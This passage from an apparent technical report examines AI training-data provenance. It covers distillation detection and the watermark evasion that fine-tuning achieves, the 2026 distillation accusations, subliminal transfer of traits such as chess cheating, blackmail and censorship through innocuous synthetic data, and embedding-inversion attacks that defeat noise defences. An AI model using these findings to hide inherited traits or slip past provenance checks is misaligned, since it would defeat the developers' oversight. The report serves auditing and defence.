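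A threshold set on the 19 experimental students was right in only 53.6 per cent of cases involving the seven public models. Using six of R1's public students to set the threshold for the seventh raised accuracy to 92.9 per cent, with no false matches. M's owner could similarly train some students of M and use them to set the threshold before testing X.

### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three cases where nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They describe the results as a preliminary exploration that can't support definite conclusions.

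The clearest case is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. Its preview version, released in November 2024, served as the reference. DeepSeek's R1 scored well above every other candidate teacher. R1 was released in January 2025 and QwQ-32B that March, so the timing would have allowed Alibaba to train on R1's text.

For R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. Rawat and colleagues also tested for a quirk of o1 and o3, which use characters outside the basic English set unusually often. They scored o1's text as written, then with those characters replaced by codes. The original should score as relatively more familiar for models trained on o1's answers. Four models that they had trained this way showed gaps of 0.057 to 0.073, while the largest gap in a comparison model was 0.037. R1's gap was 0.937, more than ten times those of o1's known students. This result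 is hard to interpret, and may be partly due to the use of a much older DeepSeek model as the reference.

GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, has no suitable earlier version, so GPT-2 XL, from 2019, was used instead. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest. But either may have been trained on o1's outputs, so a resemblance to GPT-OSS could come from OpenAI's own earlier models.

The method may also favour R1's style. It ranked R1 first for QwQ-32B, GPT-OSS and all seven public students, and the experiments with the 19 students can't rule out this bias because R1 wasn't a candidate in them. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, which helped to fund the work and has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. The claim that R1 was derived from o1 therefore needs an independent test, though the conflict of interest is no reason to reject the findings.

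### Training models for comparison

M's owner could also train two sets of *shadow models*, one on M's answers and one without them, and see which set X resembles. Chen and Du (2026) tried this in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher. They fine-tuned 50 copies of a small Llama model on the teacher's step-by-step reasoning and another 50 on ordinary reference answers.

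For each of 500 questions, they measured how well every shadow predicted the teacher's reasoning. This gave two bell curves per question, one for each set. If a suspect's result on question i is g_i, the evidence from that question is

λ_i = log [ p(g_i | distilled) / p(g_i | independent) ]

and the sum over all 500 questions is the suspect's total score.

A single question gives very little evidence, because a distilled model's result beats an independent model's only about 67 per cent of the time, a difference of roughly 0.63 standard deviations. These small differences add up over 500 questions. If the questions were statistically independent, the totals for distilled and independent models would be about 0.63 × √500, or 14, standard deviations apart. In the experiment, the totals did not overlap, and the test caught every distilled model without flagging an independent one.

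The number of shadows limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of the N independent shadows score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is (1 + k)/(N + 1). With 50 shadows, it can't fall below about 0.02. To reach 0.001, the laboratory would need at least 999 independent shadows, which would be very expensive for a model close to M's size.

Chen and Du also assume that the suspect was trained on the 500 questions, using the same procedure as the shadows. They suggest taking the questions from the teacher's usage logs. Paraphrasing M's answers before training X would weaken the signal. In a smaller experiment with 20 shadows in each set, suspects trained on paraphrases fell between the two sets, though the test still flagged them at the 5 per cent level.

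The experiment included no suspect trained on some other teacher's reasoning, a limitation the paper doesn't list but that may matter more. The independent shadows were trained on reference answers, without any model's reasoning, so such a suspect might resemble the distilled set. The laboratory would need further shadows trained on other teachers before it could accuse X's owner of using M in particular.

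The laboratory could also test whether the student trained on the questions in the company's log. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, which relies on students' tendency to answer familiar questions with unusually high confidence in each word. On a student with 32 billion weights, the method found 47 per cent of the training questions and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. Familiarity with a question doesn't show whose answer the student learned, though, and many developers train on the same public question sets.

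### Marking the answers in advance

A language model normally uses a random number to choose among likely next words. With a watermark, that number is computed from a secret key and the previous few words. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices in a long text fit those the key would have produced.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. The company said it was doing so because the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-written text. The watermark does not identify users, and it is weak in short passages and in computer code, where the model has few free choices of wording. Even a clear match shows only that Claude was probably involved in writing the text at some point.

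A student model can inherit a watermark from its training text, and researchers call such a watermark *radioactive*. In one simple scheme, the watermark's key marks half of all possible tokens as favoured, with a different half for each context. A model that never saw the marked text should choose favoured tokens 50 per cent of the time. If a student chooses them 50.5 per cent of the time, the excess is no larger than typical chance variation over 10,000 independent choices, but ten times larger than typical chance variation over a million.

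*TextSeal* (2026) describes a test for investigators who have the student model's weights. They give the student the watermarked training text, record the token it considers most likely at each position, and check whether these predictions lean toward the tokens the watermark favours. Three watermarks all transferred clearly from teacher to student, with between 1.4 and 2.2 million tokens scored for each.

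Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, a study from Meta, developed a test that needs only the suspect's answers:

1. The teacher answers 512 questions under its real key, and again under each of 999 decoy keys that it never used for customers.
2. For each set of answers, the test computes the small change to a fixed "probe" model's weights that would make those answers more likely. It does the same for the suspect's answers.
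3. It removes from each result the directions common to ordinary unmarked models, which mostly reflect the subject and the format.
4. It ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining directions match the suspect's.

If the suspect model never learned from the marked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy, so ranking first has a p-value of 0.001. The laboratory has to generate a lot of text but doesn't have to train hundreds of models.

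Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 student models of 24 designs on one teacher model's maths reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, their test detected 79 per cent of the students when the teacher's watermark depended on one token of context and 45 per cent when it depended on three. An older test that counted favoured tokens detected 29 and 1.3 per cent, respectively. Most of the students that the new test missed had failed to learn the maths, so a company would have gained little from distilling them.

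The watermark's survival depended heavily on what happened to the student next. For the three-token version, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the results were:

| Change after distillation | Students detected from their answers |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 99% |
| Removing 10% of the weights | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning, three kinds | 93% to 100% |
| Fine-tuning on multilingual maths | 4% |
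| Fine-tuning on general reasoning | 1% |

Chance alone would give one per cent, so ordinary fine-tuning on other text hid the signal almost completely. The fine-tuning also made the students slightly better at maths, so a company could hide the watermark unintentionally while improving its model. The signal was still present in the weights, and a test that used both the weights and the original training answers found it in at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned students. The laboratory might have those answers in its logs, but it would also need X's weights.

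Detection from answers was no better than chance when 10 per cent or less of the training text carried the watermark, and passed 90 per cent only when at least three-quarters did. It also worked best on the subject the student had learned from the teacher. When students were distilled on maths, tests using coding questions or general chat found almost no trace of the watermark. If X's owner mixed M's answers into a much larger collection, a negative result would be weak evidence that X wasn't trained on them. But the low sensitivity also protects a developer who picked up a few of M's answers from the web.

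Other researchers are trying to make the marks easier to detect after training. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) use a stand-in student model to choose the tokens that should leave the most detectable trace. They report stronger detection on maths, dialogue and code with little loss of quality, even when the real student's design is unknown.

*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) studies students that never see the teacher's text. A teacher that only judges which of two answers is better can still leave a mark on the student through a slight, secret preference. This mark survived ordinary later training, although fine-tuning weakened some versions of it. Training aimed at removing the mark was much more effective, cutting one effect to 1.8 percentage points. Such a mark could help detect a model trained on answers that M had scored, which tests based on M's text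 might miss entirely.

### The accusations of 2026

The first detailed accusation of the year was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the report that Toner described to the Senate committee. It relies on usage logs and attributes to each of the three companies a share of the more than 16 million exchanges with Claude made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

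| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, control of computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It described this evidence publicly but did not publish the logs, so outsiders have to trust its account.

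In April, the science adviser Michael Kratsios warned of such campaigns in a White House memo. He acknowledged, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the resulting models only appear to match American ones. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that on 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model. The accusation concerned Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released a week earlier.

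Several AI researchers replied that the government had shown no evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and argued that copying a model's output isn't intellectual property theft because the output has no copyright. This legal argument would apply even if the logs were conclusive.

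Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, objected that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". But Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) dates the launch to 9 June, 36 days before K3 came out. Fable was available for only about half of that time. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models three days after the launch, and they returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

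Xian's argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but weaker against the idea that Moonshot fine-tuned K3 on them late in training. The students in the Meta study learned from only 1,900 of their teacher's answers, and a company could add a round of fine-tuning that size in days. The reply also does not settle whether Moonshot had used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic alleged in February.

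On 8 September the NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, the agencies said that since 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

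The advisory also claimed that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. The public details mostly cover which models each company targeted and how the requests arrived. These details resemble usage-log evidence, and they support the claim of large-scale collection much better than the claim about strategy. The agencies may have secret evidence for the strategy claim, such as internal messages, but outsiders can't assess it.

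China rejected the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the ministry had not addressed the allegations against each company. As of 10 September, the companies were not publicly known to have addressed them either.

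The commerce ministry replied more fully in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a common and neutral technique and accused the United States of double standards, saying that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. NVIDIA's documented use of Qwen models gives some support to the claim about American companies, but Alibaba had released those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic says that the Chinese companies broke its terms. The reply defends distillation in general but does not settle the factual dispute about the six companies.

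Watermarks can't settle this dispute retrospectively. Anthropic announced its watermark in August, after K3's release. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises marking from launch only for models released in the EU from 2 August. A model trained on answers collected before Claude used the watermark would carry no trace of it for the key to detect. Investigators could still run behavioural tests on models with public weights, but neither Anthropic's report nor the press accounts of the advisory include results from such a test.

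### From taking answers to using them

Complete and authentic logs can show that an account received M's answers, what they contained and when. With good identifying details, they can also connect the account to a company. They can't show whether the company then trained a model on the answers, used them to compare M with its own products, or threw them away. The company's purpose has to be inferred from patterns in the questions, which can make training by far the most likely explanation, especially when thousands of accounts send variations of one request.

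Anthropic's case against MiniMax comes closest to linking collected answers to a trained model. Anthropic says that it noticed the collection before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. This is strong circumstantial evidence that MiniMax wanted the answers for training, but it doesn't show which answers went into the finished model.

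The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they affected the model. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 300 million tokens, or 0.002 per cent of the 15 trillion used to train M in the earlier example. But small amounts of good training text can have large effects late in training. In Rawat and colleagues' experiments, training a small Gemma model on about 1,000 answers from GPT-OSS raised its score on a school-maths test from 38 to 51 per cent. And if DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, as Anthropic alleges, Claude could have influenced the training without supplying any of the text.

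To measure the effect of another model's answers directly, someone would have to train the same model again without them and compare the two versions. Only the company that trained the model has the data and training recipe to do that, and for a frontier model the second run could cost as much as the first.

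## What synthetic data carries from the model that wrote it

A model can pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection with that trait, so the laboratory's synthetic dataset D may look clean and still change the models trained on it. The laboratory needs to record which model wrote D because reading D before training cannot show that it is harmless.

### A preference hidden in numbers

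Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect *subliminal learning*. They first posted their paper in 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, through a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the model reads before each conversation.
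2. They ask the teacher to continue short lists of random numbers.
3. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. The student starts from the same model as the teacher.

Cloud's team then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways. According to a press release from Nature Asia, students chose the teacher's favourite more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a control. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, note that Cloud's team also asked other language models to find the trait in the teacher's outputs, and those models failed.

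A love of owls is harmless and easy to produce with a prompt. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried more complex traits:

| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters accurately | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a female name | Numbers | French for 23.5% of such prompts | 0.0% for male names |
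| Cheated at chess | Numbers | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The controls make other explanations unlikely. In an earlier version of the counting test, the student scored 44.1 per cent, and a student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6 per cent. In chess, students whose teachers lacked the trait tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

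The French and chess students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens, which contain more information than finished text. In another test, a student learned to imitate a small random neural network from these probabilities but learned only the answer format from the text. D is therefore more likely to pass on M's traits if it includes M's probabilities as well as M's words.

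### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about when this must happen. Let θ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and L the loss for the trait, which is lower when a model has more of it. The teacher acquires the trait in one small step:

Δ = −ε∇L(θ)

Now take an unrelated input x. If J is the matrix showing how each output on x responds to each weight, the teacher's step changes its outputs on x by about JΔ. The student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a step size of η, its weights change by

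s = ηJᵀJΔ

To first order, this changes the student's loss on the trait by

∇L · s = −(1/ε) Δ · s = −(η/ε) |JΔ|²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's trait loss falls or stays the same, even though x has nothing to do with the trait. The loss stays the same only if the teacher's step left its outputs on x unchanged. The usual loss for matching a language model's probabilities adds a factor between Jᵀ and J, but that factor can't reverse the sign.

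The proof needs a shared start, small steps, and a student that tries to match the teacher's outputs. If the student starts from other weights, with its own matrix K, the overlap between its step and the teacher's becomes

s · Δ = η(KΔ) · (teacher's outputs − student's outputs)

This can be positive or negative, and most of the difference in outputs now comes from the models' separate histories. In that case, the theorem neither predicts transfer nor rules it out.

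*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem's guarantee covers only the first step of training, while real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested training over many steps, using a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs that had no meaning. They trained a teacher to classify digits, then trained a student to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise alone. The student classified 55 per cent of digits correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

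The student's updates pointed slightly towards digit reading on 78 per cent of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, although the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, at least, a small but persistent push explains the whole effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak push towards the teacher's trait in a language model.

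### How numbers can encode a trait

Hadley and Gultepe treat the teacher as something close to a random network. In their account, a prompt about owls changes which numbers the teacher generates, through accidental connections in its weights. A student with the same accidental connections can acquire the preference for owls by learning to imitate those numbers.

One experiment tested whether the signal depends on meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if the signal depended on such associations.

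The account also explains why shuffling the teacher's numbers nearly destroyed the effect in several models. But in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that order matters much less in some other models. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then drew new numbers at random with those frequencies. Students of three small Pythia models still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, while students of four OLMo models showed 5 to 36 per cent. An auditor might detect that the trait had changed the frequencies, but only by comparing the numbers with those the same model writes without the trait.

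The mapping from traits to numbers is also not entirely random. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) measured how each of 30 traits in a category affected a student's preference for the other 29. Related traits tended to rise together, and teachers with related traits tended to shift their numbers in similar ways. In 75.3 per cent of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than for emerald. The connections between traits and numbers may be accidental but regular enough for similar prompts to have similar effects.

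A student can even pick up a teacher's focus on a subject without its attitude to that subject. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that expressed hatred of cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats in 39 per cent of answers. The figure was 42 per cent for students of a teacher that expressed love of cats, and 8 per cent for the original model. If M has a fault, testing its students only for that same fault may therefore miss what they learned.

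### When the effect disappears

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) called the effect fragile. They trained one student model under a system prompt naming ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves, its teacher's favourite animal, in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt, but in 0.9 per cent under Qwen's default prompt. They also did not find it after full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change, and concluded that low-rank adapters caused the effect.

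*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) showed that this conclusion was wrong. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a fully fine-tuned student named cats 3 per cent of the time, while a student trained with a rank-1 adapter named them 87 per cent of the time. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Data that seemed safe in a small trial can therefore be unsafe in a full run that uses more data from the same teacher.

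The transfer of preferences also depends on the stage of pretraining. Tang and colleagues found that early checkpoints of a small Pythia model could learn a strong preference but barely pass it on through numbers. The effect rose sharply later in pretraining, and the abilities to transmit and to acquire a preference developed separately. Numbers from the checkpoint at step 85,000 affected later checkpoints more than that checkpoint itself, so a dataset that has little effect on the checkpoint that produced it may still affect others.

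A better test is to search for the instruction that the teacher was following. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) look for the system prompt that would have made the original model most likely to write the dataset. Their method first optimizes a list of numbers that stands in for the prompt, then asks the model to put those numbers into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data.

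This prompt contained the name of the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from Qwen2.5-7B. A language model that read examples and proposed prompts never named the animal. The method also recovered traits from data that had little effect on Llama students. Those students did acquire the traits after Hu and colleagues added 16 arbitrary tokens to their system prompt. A student's normal behaviour is therefore weak evidence that its training data was free of such traits.

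The method works only on traits that a short prompt can describe, and Hu and colleagues tested it only on datasets that researchers had built to contain a hidden trait. For the number sequences, they ran it on the model that had written the data. A laboratory that hasn't recorded which model wrote D wouldn't know which model to use.

### Does it cross model families?

Most laboratories could reasonably argue that subliminal learning poses little risk to them, because they train on ordinary answers, often from a different model family, rather than on number lists from a model with a preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different base models.

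Tang and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. For each relationship between teacher and student, they counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
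| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a starting point, but the effect is usually small when they don't. The larger cross-model effects in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. However, those probabilities covered the names of animals, and in one transfer between Pythia models of different sizes, almost nothing passed once Tang and colleagues excluded the names.

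Ordinary answers, however, can contain faint traces of a trait that a filter misses. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on a Qwen model's answers to 20,000 general prompts. The Qwen model often denied documented facts about subjects that China censors. Conmy removed the only four answers that touched on such subjects. The Llama model nevertheless went from denying 1 per cent of the facts to denying about 35 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the Qwen model.

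Blackmail transferred less consistently. Conmy used a Gemma model that chose blackmail almost every time in a contrived test. Training on its answers had almost no effect on a Qwen student's blackmail rate, but raised an NVIDIA student's from about 5 to 26 per cent. Deleting the answers to role-play prompts made no difference, but replacing them with answers from a better-behaved model cut the rate to 8.7 per cent.

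Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports the same pattern in Gemini. A Gemini 3 Flash base model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers learned from them to blackmail in a similar test and to refuse to believe that the year was 2026. Deleting the most relevant 5 to 10 per cent of prompts barely helped, but replacing the answers to those prompts with other models' answers removed both faults. The replacements probably worked because they showed Flash how to behave differently, whereas deletion left it to generalize from Pro's remaining answers. The DeepMind team argues that this isn't subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models started from different weights.

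A dataset can also pass on a trait even when the teacher wrote none of the data. Hu and colleagues used a small OLMo model to select, from 740,000 existing pairs of answers, the 25,000 that best fitted an instruction to flatter the user. Training on these pairs made students more sycophantic, including students from unrelated model families.

The reply is therefore mostly right about traits hidden in numbers but too optimistic about ordinary text. It also depends on knowing that the teacher and student are unrelated, which company names don't establish. For instance, if NVIDIA trained one of its Qwen-based Nemotron models on text from Qwen, the teacher and student might share a base despite their different names.

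### The minimum record

Filtering changes what D contains but not which model wrote it. If the laboratory later finds a fault in M, it needs to find every student that M's data could have affected. The smallest record that allows this has five parts:

| What to record | What the search would miss without it |
|---|---|
| The hash of each dataset and of its parent datasets | Filtered, mixed or rewritten copies |
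| The hash of every model that wrote, rewrote, labelled, scored or selected the data | The link between a faulty teacher and the dataset |
| The base checkpoint of each of those models | Other teachers with a fault from the same base |
| The system prompt, and any adapter or other change to the teacher | Faults that aren't in the teacher's stored weights |
| For each training run, the starting checkpoint, the datasets and the resulting model | The students |

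The system prompt is easy to overlook when recording the source of synthetic data. In the basic number experiment, the teacher and student have identical weights until the student's training begins, and only the prompt gives the teacher its trait. A record that identified the teacher by its weights alone would list the teacher prompted to love owls and the same model without the prompt as one source.

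Suppose the laboratory learns that the prompt it used while M wrote D made M deceptive. The search has four steps:

1. Find every dataset that M produced, scored or selected under that prompt, then every dataset that contains or descends from one of them.
2. Find every training run that read any of these datasets, and list the resulting models.
3. Add those models' fine-tunes, merges and other descendants, and any system that uses one of them as a component.
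4. Treat each model on the list as a possible faulty teacher and repeat the search until nothing new appears.

The third step has to include components because a trait can spread beyond text. Amjith and colleagues used a student model, trained only on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored cats, to interpret prompts for an image generator. Given the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the generator drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often than it did with the original model, although nobody had retrained the part that produces the images.

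The search will probably return more models than the laboratory can examine at once, so it can use their base checkpoints to decide which to examine first. A student that started from M's weights is the most likely to have picked up a hidden trait. A student that started from other weights is less urgent if it trained on numbers, but no less urgent if it trained on thousands of ordinary answers.

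Recording sources for whole datasets is enough to find every exposed student, but if D mixes text from many models, this method will also flag students that never saw the faulty part. The laboratory can avoid this by storing with each answer a four-byte number that identifies the job that produced it, which adds 40 megabytes for ten million answers. It should sign these entries like its other lineage records and keep them even if it deletes D, because deleting D doesn't change the students already trained on it.

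When the laboratory buys text from an outside model, it can still record its own prompts, but the provider may not disclose the model's base. The entry should then list the base as "unknown". If the search treated an unknown base as different from the student's, it would put some of the students most likely to share the fault at the bottom of the list.

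## What embeddings and cached activations reveal

The embedding store E and the activation cache A hold numbers that M computed from text, so each has two parents, M and the text. Someone who obtains the numbers may be able to work back to the text, learn something about the model, or both. Unless an inventory lists E under both M and the documents, the laboratory will miss it either when a user asks for a document to be deleted or when someone searches for M's descendants.

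### Recovering text from an embedding

Companies have often stored embeddings in place of text, assuming that nobody could turn the numbers back into words. A method from 2023 called Vec2Text showed otherwise. It works by guessing and correcting:

1. A small language model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, reads the target embedding and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model.
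3. A second small model reads the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two, then writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the target.

To recover text from embeddings, an attacker must be able to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights, and anyone with an account can query a commercial service. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) reports that the original attack recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly, and that some later methods need only a few leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Keeping the model private therefore only partly protects the embeddings.

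Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. Training it on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five GPUs. They then tried to recover 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories, with at most five corrections per text. The table shows the share they recovered exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing.

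| Type of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health figure is for instructions containing words such as "symptom" or "doctor", not for patients' records. Many of these instructions may have followed stock phrasing that a language model could partly guess. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how well the attack does without the embedding, so their results don't show how much of the text was recovered from the embedding rather than guessed. They also didn't measure how often the attack recovered names and numbers correctly, which matters most for privacy.

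Passwords are better evidence that embeddings preserve exact characters, because stock phrasing is little help in guessing a password like "huevos1998". In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to recover leaked passwords from embeddings made by ada-002, an older OpenAI model. They recovered 36 per cent of the easy passwords, 22 per cent of the medium ones and 4 per cent of the hard ones.

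### Longer texts

Exact recovery becomes much rarer as texts get longer. Seputis and colleagues recovered 94 per cent of 32-token texts from GTR-base embeddings, but only 8.1 per cent of texts averaging 81 tokens from ada-002 embeddings. Their guesses for the longer texts still contained most of the right words, but for news articles cut off at 128 tokens, even the word overlap was poor.

Part of this decline comes from how the researchers trained the attack. A version trained on texts of up to 128 tokens recovered under 5 per cent of the 32-token texts, while the original researchers had reported 60.9 per cent with a version made for that length. The embedding is also large enough to hold the text. An ada-002 embedding has 1,536 numbers, which take up 6,144 bytes at four bytes each, while an 81-token text takes up roughly 400 bytes. A better attack might therefore recover more.

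Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write a whole clinical trial summary, averaging 304 tokens, from one embedding. When they embedded the model's output, the new embeddings had an average cosine similarity of up to 0.87 with the originals, compared with 0.77 for a version of Vec2Text retrained on the same kind of text. The model recovered much of the meaning but did not reliably recover the wording.

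They also averaged the embeddings of two unrelated trials and had the model write a summary from the result, which described a trial that had never taken place. Two medically trained experts were each shown pairs of a real summary and a generated one, and mistook the generated one for the real one in 44 per cent of pairs. An attacker who recovers a fluent medical summary therefore can't tell which details are true. But the embeddings did contain information about the patients' sex and age, since moving an embedding in the corresponding direction changed those details in the generated text. If the document is sensitive, revealing even that information may be harmful.

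None of these experiments inverted a single embedding of a document thousands of tokens long, so they don't establish how much of such a document an attacker could recover. But real stores rarely keep one embedding per long document. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), joint guidance from Germany's data protection authorities, describes the usual arrangement, in which a program cuts each document into short passages and embeds each one separately. If the laboratory cuts a 10,000-token contract into 100-token passages, E will hold 100 embeddings of it, and the length that matters for inversion will be 100 tokens.

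### Protecting embeddings with noise

The usual defence is to add a small random amount to every number in an embedding, typically with a standard deviation of 0.01. This barely affects search but badly disrupts Vec2Text, because the attacker has to compare a noisy target with a noisy embedding of the guess. In an embedding of 768 numbers, the noise has a length of about 0.01 × √768 = 0.28. The difference between two noisy embeddings contains noise of length 0.39, which can hide the remaining error in a good guess.

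Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, got around this by training a network to remove noise before the guessing begins. They assumed that the attacker never sees a clean embedding, so they couldn't train the network by comparing its output with the right answer. They used a result from statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate. If y is a noisy embedding with d numbers and h is the denoising network, the quantity

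|h(y) − y|² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

equals, on average, the squared error against the clean embedding. The divergence, div h, measures how strongly the network's output follows small changes in its input. A network that returns y unchanged has a divergence of d and therefore scores dσ², which is the average squared length of the noise. Training pushes the score below that.

They measured recovery with BLEU, a score out of 100 for matching sequences of words. For GTR-base embeddings, the results were:

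| Attack | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Vec2Text on clean embeddings | 62.5 |
| Vec2Text trained and tested on noisy embeddings | 19.2 |
| Denoising first | 48.8 |

All the tests limited texts to 32 tokens. On news items, which averaged 61 tokens before truncation, the new attack scored only 7.9, but Vec2Text scored only 10.2 on them even without noise. The new attack's low score is therefore weak evidence that noise protects longer texts.

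Rounding each number to eight bits also looked effective in the study by Seputis and colleagues, cutting BLEU from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection of documents without making search worse. However, they used attack models trained on unrounded embeddings. An attacker could train on rounded ones instead, and the results with noise suggest that such training can recover much of what the defence seemed to hide.

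### What the numbers reveal about the model

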